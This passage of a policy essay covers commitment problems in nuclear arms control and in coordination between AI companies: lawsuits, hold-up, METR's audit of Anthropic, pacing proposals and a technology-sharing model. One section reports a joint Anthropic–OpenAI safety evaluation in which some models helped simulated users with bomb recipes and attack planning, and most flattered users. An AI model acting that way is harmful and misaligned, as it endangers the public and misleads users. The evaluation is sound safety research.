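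In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He complained that the limits would expire, that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and that the inspections were too weak. The first complaint is about a commitment problem, since by the time the limits expired Iran would have been richer and free to enrich as much uranium as it liked. Perkovich's *No Losers* attributes the withdrawal to Trump's loathing of Barack Obama, whose government had negotiated the deal, and to a delusion that he could force Iran into better terms. It adds that many foreign observers think the United States is powerful enough to leave agreements without severe consequences. The expiry dates had been in the text since 2015, and one American government had accepted them, so the change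 of president seems to explain the withdrawal better than any change in the balance of power.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA thinks would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran was able to reverse its 2015 concessions, but doing so took years.

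When the United States tried to use the snapback clause in 2020, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that a country that had left the deal couldn't invoke its penalties. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before it would have lapsed. Russia and China had failed to stop this and refused to recognise the result. The clause worked as designed, but Iran didn't come back into compliance. American sanctions already covered most of Iran's trade, so the UN sanctions added less pressure, and a penalty that has already been imposed deters only if somebody can credibly offer to lift it.

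### Inspectors after an attack

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to its report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published. (According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran asked them to leave.) On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides signed an agreement on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board demanded a fuller account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over, ten weeks after signing it.

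A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its targets included nuclear facilities, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that gave them sixty days to negotiate a final agreement. The dispute of 1946 soon recurred. Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted that this could happen only after a final deal, as News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports. The sixty days ended on 17 August without a final agreement, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such step in twenty years.

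In the most recent quarter, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the four Western powers on the IAEA's board as saying that the agency has "lost continuity of knowledge" about the enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran has added conditions for readmitting inspectors. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister said they would have to wait until the war was definitively over, and two weeks later the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks.

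Iran argues that inspections would help its enemies. The deputy minister suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, and Tehran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (The Jewish Press, 2026) replies that openness is the surest protection against attack, and that a country with nothing to hide would let the inspectors in. It also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges Iran to accept inspections regardless of what happened to the 2015 deal.

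That reply is right about the law, but its claim about security is too strong. Inspectors were in Iran when the bombing started, and an accurate report on what survived would help anyone planning another raid, which American officials have threatened. But the bombed sites are also where a government hiding bomb material would least want inspectors. In Iraq, the pattern of obstruction helped show what Saddam Hussein feared, but Iran has refused access at exactly the sites where both fear of attack and a wish to hide material could be motives, so we can't tell from its refusals which matters more.

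On 5 December 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that the United States had broken both of its agreements with Iran. According to the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed, he found the second breach stranger because the president who broke the agreement had also signed it. Araghchi is hardly a neutral source, but if he is even partly right, a state can break an agreement without a change of government.

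### New START: limits without inspections

Neither side had to go first under New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, because both accepted the same limits on the same timetable. Each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). The two sides were roughly equal in strength, and both kept the deal for about a decade.

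The pandemic stopped inspections under New START in March 2020, and they never resumed. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. He said that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russia's strategic air bases and now wanted to inspect them as well. Iran, a far weaker state, made the same argument two years later.

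The treaty allowed either side to withdraw at three months' notice but had no provision for suspending it. Russia suspended it anyway, a form of reneging between secret cheating and open withdrawal. It said it was complying but removed the means of checking. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. American officials later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but they could not confirm it.

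Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, treats the suspension as typical, arguing that the United States follows its treaties strictly while hostile states ignore them when they become inconvenient. Perkovich is more critical of the United States. He writes that Russia has tended to cheat, as when it deployed a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, while the United States has tended to withdraw, as it did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 although Russia was complying. He also suggests that cheating can indicate that the military balance has shifted against the cheater since the treaty was signed, as Powell's model would predict. But the more immediate cause of the 2023 suspension was surely the war in Ukraine. Russia may have wanted to protect its bases, put pressure on the United States over Ukraine, or both.

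New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so Putin had proposed that both informally keep to its limits for another year. Washington showed no interest and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all.

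A Russian envoy said New START was not extended because Washington wanted to use what Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) calls a "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently the spare warheads that the United States could load onto existing missiles. Sputnik is Russian state media, and the offer suited Moscow because it would have kept a ceiling on American forces without requiring Russia to readmit inspectors. Washington's case is that it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and China's arsenal is growing quickly. Beijing says its arsenal is still much too small for it to join. Nanias's *Šen-čen* (2026) recounts that when the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no limits, verification or timetable. A bargain between two roughly equal rivals had become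 unattractive to the United States largely because of China's growth.

### Can political upheaval help?

President Biden extended New START within days of taking office in 2021, when it was about to expire, whereas President Trump left a deal that his predecessor had made. A promise may therefore last only until the next election, and Perkovich writes that many countries now doubt whether the United States can be trusted in negotiations. However, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic upheaval makes arms control more likely, because it makes rivals less sure of their beliefs about each other.

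She starts with a state that has firm expectations about its rival. If it is confident that the rival has little reason to cheat, it settles for an informal understanding. If it is confident that the rival would cheat, it signs nothing. A new leader or a wave of riots makes either state less sure. The state that trusted its rival now "hedges" by writing the understanding down and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. The state that expected cheating now sees some chance that cooperation would work and takes the risk, but only with intrusive inspections.

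Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal is worth 20 to a state if its partner is honest. If the partner cheats, the state loses 30 if nobody checks, 15 if the two exchange reports, and nothing if inspectors are there to catch the cheating in time. The state also loses 2 through reports or 6 through inspections, counting both money and exposed secrets.

| Chance that the partner would cheat | Informal deal | Deal with reports | Deal with inspections | Best choice |
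|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 14.5 | 12 | Informal deal |
| 20% | 10 | 11 | 10 | Reports |
| 60% | −10 | −3 | 2 | Inspections |
| 90% | −25 | −13.5 | −4 | No deal |

A state that becomes less confident in its partner moves from the first row to the second. A state that becomes less certain of its enemy's bad faith moves from the last row to the third and signs the agreement, even though it still thinks its enemy will probably cheat.

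Vaynman tests the argument on a collection of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She defines arms control broadly enough to include the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany. Vaynman (2014), the doctoral dissertation of the same title, covers the years 1816 to 2007. The statistical tests compare pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing. They measure upheaval in two ways, by changes of leader or cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Separate regression models estimate how upheaval affects a pair's chance of signing and the level of monitoring, controlling for factors such as the balance of power and the cost of monitoring. In the dissertation, both kinds of upheaval made an agreement more likely, and the effect on monitoring depended on the two states' prior relations, as she had predicted.

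Vaynman also follows four negotiations in detail: those behind the agreements between Egypt and Israel in 1979 and between India and Pakistan in 1999, the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the Iran deal, which followed the election of a new Iranian president in 2013. In September 1987, Reagan met his advisers to settle how much verification to demand in the missile treaty, and they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been writing memos about Reagan's troubles after the Iran-Contra scandal. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the treaty.

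The finding offers an answer to the old jibe, which Perkovich repeats, that arms control is possible only when relations are too good to need it. But Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival is ambiguous evidence for a theory about uncertainty. He really did want a treaty, so his example fits just as well with the simpler idea that some new leaders are better partners. Evidence from riots avoids this problem, since riots don't install a reformer, but they do push a government to spend less on weapons, as Vaynman recognises. That gives the government a reason to want a deal whatever the other side believes.

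Her tests also concern which agreements states sign and how they monitor them, not whether those agreements survive the next upheaval. By that standard the Iran deal was a success. The table can show how much survival matters. In the third row, inspections make the deal worth 2. If signing also means permanently giving up something worth 10, a 20 per cent chance that a later government will withdraw cancels the gain. Upheaval may make an agreement possible, but a state that expects more upheaval should be careful about what it gives up to get one.

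### What carries over to AI

Once the laggard in the data-centre example had disbanded its crash programme, it would be in much the same position as Iran in 2016. But Iran could rebuild what it had given up, because enriching uranium was no harder in 2021 than in 2015. An AI programme that stopped for three years would have to compete with a rival that had kept advancing.

The 1946 dispute over who should act first applies partly to AI. The United States would still have known how to build a bomb after scrapping all of its bombs, and a developer would still know how to train a model after deleting it. But only the United States had the bomb then, so one side had to act first. Two states about a year apart in AI could accept the same limit on the same day, as the United States and Russia did in New START.

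Iran and Russia both turned inspectors away once they thought the inspecting side was helping to attack the sites. An AI agreement would face the same risk, perhaps from a dispute unrelated to computing, such as one over Taiwan.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons and material in what inspectors can count. New START could remain useful through almost six years without inspections because missiles and submarines are large, few and slow to build. In 2025 the IAEA could report that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it lost track of the material within weeks of losing access. Inspectors can't measure a training method as they measure uranium, and a thief can copy a finished model without removing the original. Perkovich thinks that states can't verifiably limit cyber capabilities at all, and that the most they can do is agree not to attack certain targets. Advanced chips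 are the part of AI most like missiles, since they are physical objects from a small number of factories. However, if training methods kept improving, inspectors who counted chips would learn less each year about what their owner could do.

The timetables in these agreements also suit AI poorly. Iran's limits were to run for ten or fifteen years and New START's for ten, followed by a five-year extension. A state can tolerate three months' notice of withdrawal when its rival needs years to build new submarines, but three months is a quarter of the gap for a party about a year behind in AI.

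## When the rivals are AI companies

Iran and Russia could turn inspectors away because no court could force them to grant access, but a government can enforce agreements between companies. If OpenAI breaks a contract with its competitor Anthropic, Anthropic can sue, and a judge can award damages or order OpenAI to do what it promised. In Powell's model, a deal fails because nobody can enforce promises about the future, so two companies in the same country should have almost no commitment problem.

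Courts enforce some promises much better than others. A judge can easily tell whether a company paid $10 million for computing power, but not whether it developed a model "carefully". Lawsuits also take years, while the leading AI companies are often only months apart. A company that expects to be far ahead by the time a court rules may not worry much about damages.

Competition law makes some of the most useful promises impossible to enforce. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are especially hard on agreements to limit output. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models, a judge might see that as an agreement to limit output, whatever their motives. In that case, neither could sue the other for breaking it, and their customers might sue both. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits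 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination that would help to slow AI are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies run less legal risk when they share safety test results, or when one of them slows down on its own, but these steps do less to bind a rival.

Companies also lose secrets when staff change jobs. California, where many leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids engineers to take files or confidential methods with them, but it is hard to police what they remember. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Since rivals already learn a good deal this way, a company may lose less than a state would by opening its research to them.

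The same movement of staff can make a promise more credible, because a company that breaks its word on safety may lose researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. His account flatters his own company, but the incentive is plausible.

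Another difficulty is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers forbid it in their contracts, but providers can find it hard to distinguish from safety testing, because both involve sending a model thousands of unusual questions and keeping the answers.

### The hold-up problem

Commitment problems also arise in ordinary business. In a hold-up problem, once one party has invested in a relationship, the other can demand better terms, because the investment is worth much less outside it. Oliver Williamson and other economists developed the idea in the 1970s, partly to explain why firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them.

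Suppose a software company would have to spend $30 million to rebuild its product around a rival's AI model, which would add $50 million to the product's earnings. The rival offers to supply the model for $10 million, so the software company expects a profit of $10 million. Once the software company has spent the $30 million, however, the rival can threaten to cut it off unless it pays more. The software company would then pay up to $50 million to keep the model. If they settle halfway, at $25 million, the software company loses $5 million overall. If it foresees this, it won't invest, although the two companies together would have gained $20 million (assuming that supplying the model costs the rival nothing).

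The investment weakens the investor's bargaining position, much as giving up the islands would have weakened Finland's. A long fixed-price contract is the obvious remedy, but it would also have to cover how fast the model must respond, whether the customer gets the next version, and what happens if the customer starts to compete with the supplier. The supplier can exploit whatever the contract leaves out. A merger would remove the conflict, but competition authorities might block one between leading AI developers.

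A supplier can do similar harm without asking for more money. In June 2025, after news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply its main competitor, but Windsurf had built its product around Claude and had to find another supplier quickly.

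Shared oversight can create the same dependence. A company might slow its own research because a rival has promised inspections, and if the inspections stop, the company can't recover that investment.

### Testing a competitor's models

The best direct evidence on sharing between AI companies comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) in June and early July. Each company used the other's models through the same interface that paying developers use. Both also relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests.

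Anthropic's testers did not use the models' private reasoning. They left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it didn't work well with their tools, and they did not test GPT-5, which wasn't available yet. To reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding, the companies exchanged their results before publishing them on 27 August.

An automated agent built on Claude did the most laborious part of the work, placing the models in invented situations and holding long conversations with them. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually with the model's identity hidden. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. The testers found no model from either company severely misaligned, meaning badly at odds with its developers' intentions. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who made clearly harmful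 requests, including for improvised bomb recipes and advice on attacking sporting events, and asking directly was often enough. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

In the report's summary, Bowman and colleagues rate o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. But in the detailed findings, they group o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures. They warn against precise comparisons, partly because they had more access to and experience with their own models.

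OpenAI (2025) published a parallel report on Claude. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, the Claude models generally did well at following instructions in the right order of priority and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong. OpenAI also tested the models for scheming and for vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

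The exercise shows that competitors can let each other look for faults and publish what they find. But it was a weak test of the commitment problem. Apart from the relaxed filters, each company got roughly the access any customer could buy. Neither handed over weights, training methods or an unreleased model, so neither had much to fear from a breach. Each was also about to publish criticism of the other, which gave both a reason to be fair.

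Between the tests and the publication of the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, dates the announcement to 1 August and says Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms. According to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, those terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that its conduct was "industry standard".

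The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic promised to keep access open for "benchmarking and safety evaluations". It also reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety, which sounds a lot like benchmarking. The two companies evidently disagreed about where testing ends and product development begins, and Anthropic, as the supplier, could act on its own view at once. An agreement that protects safety testing would need to define exactly which tests count, and ideally let somebody other than the supplier decide.

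### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a much more ambitious promise in its 2018 charter. It warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start assisting that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

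If rivals believed this promise, the company in front could spend an extra six months on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI's charter is not a contract with any rival, so Anthropic could hardly sue OpenAI for breaking it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a project shares its values and how close the project is to AGI, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that a competitor falls short on one or the other.

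The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory and AGI seemed far away. Since then it has taken many billions of dollars from investors who expect it to compete. By 2026 the condition was arguably close to being met. Anthropic was ahead on many measures, and employees across the industry were warning that their companies might soon automate AI research. OpenAI kept competing, and was aiming to build its own AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Whatever the clause's formal standing, OpenAI's conduct gives a rival no reason to rely on it.

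### Outsiders in place of rivals

A company that won't show its unreleased models to a competitor may show them to a third party that works for neither. The leading example is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

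From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its researchers interviewed employees and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

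Readers of the report can't check much of this. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could black out anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything that mattered to those conclusions. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing passages include the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further.

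Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is the trade-off between transparency and security in a commercial setting, and even someone who cares only about safety would find his second reason hard to dismiss.

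The arrangement comes fairly close to the neutral inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman thought could eliminate the trade-off. OpenAI learned how fast Anthropic was moving but not how Anthropic did it. There is also some reason to trust METR, which has published criticism of Anthropic that an evaluator mainly trying to please its host probably would not have published. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of Anthropic's models and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

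But METR can do this work only while companies keep inviting it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An accurate report can also make a rival less careful. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, companies that know they are close to each other cut safety the most. If OpenAI's managers read that their nearest competitor has doubled its pace, they may well decide to hurry.

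Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Suppose a company fires a researcher for telling an evaluator more than its rules on sensitive information allow. The company may insist that it was protecting its secrets, while the researcher may insist that talking to the evaluator was part of the job. Outsiders could hardly tell who was right, and both might be partly right if the rules didn't make clear what an evaluator was allowed to hear. Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more guarded in interviews, and evaluators would then learn less.

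The White House has asked for outside evaluation across the industry. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to maintain technical controls on its models, an internal team and an external auditor to check those controls, and an independent board committee to oversee the arrangement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

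In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

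An audit could still lead each company to find and fix its own faults, but it would do less to reassure a rival. To know whether Meta's controls work, Google would have to trust an auditor that Meta chose and that reports to Meta's board. Investors rely on accountants whom companies choose and pay, but those accountants follow common standards and can be sued for negligence. If AI auditors used common methods and published their results, Google could compare the results and might have a reason to match a careful competitor instead of assuming the worst.

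### Would anyone slow down first?

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace", or deliberately slow, the automation of AI research. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter, printed in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

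Endorsing the letter committed neither company to anything, but it may have changed what each believed about the other. If OpenAI's managers had assumed that everyone at Anthropic wanted to race, they now knew that many people there would welcome a joint slowdown. This kind of knowledge can be enough to make both sides hold back in the trust dilemma described by Katzke and Futerman, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

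Amodei's September essay went further. He proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with each other, and after that there would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, although he didn't insist on that order. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also bring in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

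Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also backed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker promise, because a company can use a model it hasn't released to build the next one. METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of Anthropic's acceleration.

How much evaluators would change a rival's incentives depends on the penalty for getting caught. Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both go slowly and 3 if both race, while a company that races alone earns 10. Evaluators have an even chance of catching a company that breaks a promise to go slowly. Racing alone gains a company 2, so the penalty must be larger than 4 to remove the temptation. If the penalty is only a few days of bad publicity, accurate reports from the evaluators will not stop the race.

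In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for a law that would provide some of the missing enforcement. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by then. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. If so, the companies face the same problem as states that want inspections without exposing their secrets.

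Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. A rival that is behind has a more selfish reason to object, since a general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have preserved the American lead. Altman's and Musk's support suggests that this objection doesn't rule out an agreement, although neither gave up much by expressing support.

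Anthropic also appears to have made a sacrifice. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

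Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause had happened, since nobody outside saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. But Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law wasn't written with AI safety in mind, but here it does more than the essay to make Anthropic's account believable.

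A delay at one company probably has little effect on the industry's speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed across a whole jurisdiction. One company's delay provides little of that control if its smaller experiments continue and its competitors don't stop.

The delay also gives rivals little reason to follow, because they benefit from it whether they slow down or not. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. That may be true, but a conditional pledge at least offers competitors something in return for their restraint. To act on it, they would need a way to confirm that everyone had slowed down, and probably a government willing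 to exempt the arrangement from competition law.

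## Sharing technology so that the weaker party keeps its leverage

A state or company in the lead can offer its rivals some of its technology as well as its own restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard stays out of the race for a dangerous breakthrough and the leader keeps sharing its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and also helps states run civil reactors. Strengthening a rival usually makes the rival's later promises harder to rely on, as Finland feared in 1939. But it can also make the leader's promise to keep sharing credible, because a laggard that can still race can punish the leader for stopping.

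The paper is a preliminary draft, and no later published version seems to exist. CERIS, a Belgian institute that lists Trager's publications, dates it to 2022 but names no journal.

### How the model works

In the model, two states start with different stocks of AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which directly lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and every accident lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whichever state caused it. At the end of the period, the state that is ahead can give some of its knowledge to the other.

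Each discovery yields α per period. If both states have the discovery, they split this amount, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets the full amount. Each advance at the frontier has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the contest. The winner then gets τ in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss of κ.

Without a deal, the states race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both do research until one wins. Otherwise, a state drops out once it has fallen far enough behind.

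Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, they race and never return to the deal. The leader knows it will reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one is experimenting.

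In the data-centre example, the leader might hand over each of its training methods a year after finding it, as long as the laggard trained nothing above the agreed size. Stafford and Trager similarly suggest a rule that the leader must share all research up to a certain date, or a schedule for disclosing particular milestones.

### Why paying the laggard can fail

Paying the laggard to stay out does not stop the leader's advantage from growing, although it may seem simpler and safer than sharing technology.

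Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead and makes one more each year, and that a laggard four discoveries behind would give up even without payment. The leader promises to pay the laggard at the end of each year in which the laggard does no research. If the laggard does no research for two years, the gap reaches four, and the leader has no reason to make the second payment. The laggard can foresee this, so it will start racing at the beginning of the second year, while it is only three behind. But then the first payment gains the leader nothing, so the leader won't make it, and the laggard races from the start. Paying in advance doesn't help, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

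Stafford and Trager found that payments unravel like this when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off, because the laggard can then predict roughly when the leader will stop paying. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough to be worth having. With some settings of the model, payments work when sharing technology doesn't.

Sharing technology keeps the laggard from falling further behind, so the leader has as much to fear from a race in the tenth year as in the first. In Powell's terms, the deal prevents the shift in power that would otherwise destroy the credibility of the leader's promise, at least until the breakthrough.

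### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

The table below is an illustration calculated from the model's rules, using settings from one of Stafford and Trager's graphs. Each state doing research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery per period, and each frontier discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. For each state doing research, accidents reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. A discovery yields 0.9 per period, winning yields 1, losing yields −4, and the discount factor is 0.95. Apart from the gaps and percentages, the table's figures are present values, measured in units of one period's research cost.

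| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from racing rather than keeping the deal | Leader's gain from withholding a discovery | Cost to the leader of the race that follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +4.1 | 9 | 12.3 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.2 | 9 | 9.8 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −5.8 | 9 | 8.5 | Leader stops sharing |

Both sides keep the deal only when the leader is two discoveries ahead, and even then the leader only slightly prefers sharing. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning the race to give up that chance in exchange for free technology. At a gap of three, the leader keeps its discovery and accepts the race that follows. Sharing would halve its earnings from the discovery, from 0.9 to 0.45 per period, a permanent loss worth 9. The race would reduce the leader's payoff by only 8.5, because the laggard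 is less likely to win when it is further behind.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries come fairly often, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, ordinary discoveries have moderate value, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high. With some parameter values, several gap sizes work. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, since a distant laggard will either accept the deal or drop out on its own. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap size works.

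The surprising condition is that the stakes must be high. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard in the example would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. The leader shares only because it might lose a race, and with lower stakes it doesn't fear that enough.

It would be unwise to base policy for Washington and Beijing on these figures, because nobody can say how many discoveries a lead of about a year amounts to, or whether it is too many. The condition about the breakthrough matters more. If the breakthrough is distant, a laggard that cheats loses many years of shared technology, but if both governments came to think that the next discovery might be the last, the laggard would have little left to lose. The model keeps the chance of a breakthrough constant. Real governments would revise their estimates, and the deal could fall apart when a breakthrough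 seemed close, which is when it would matter most.

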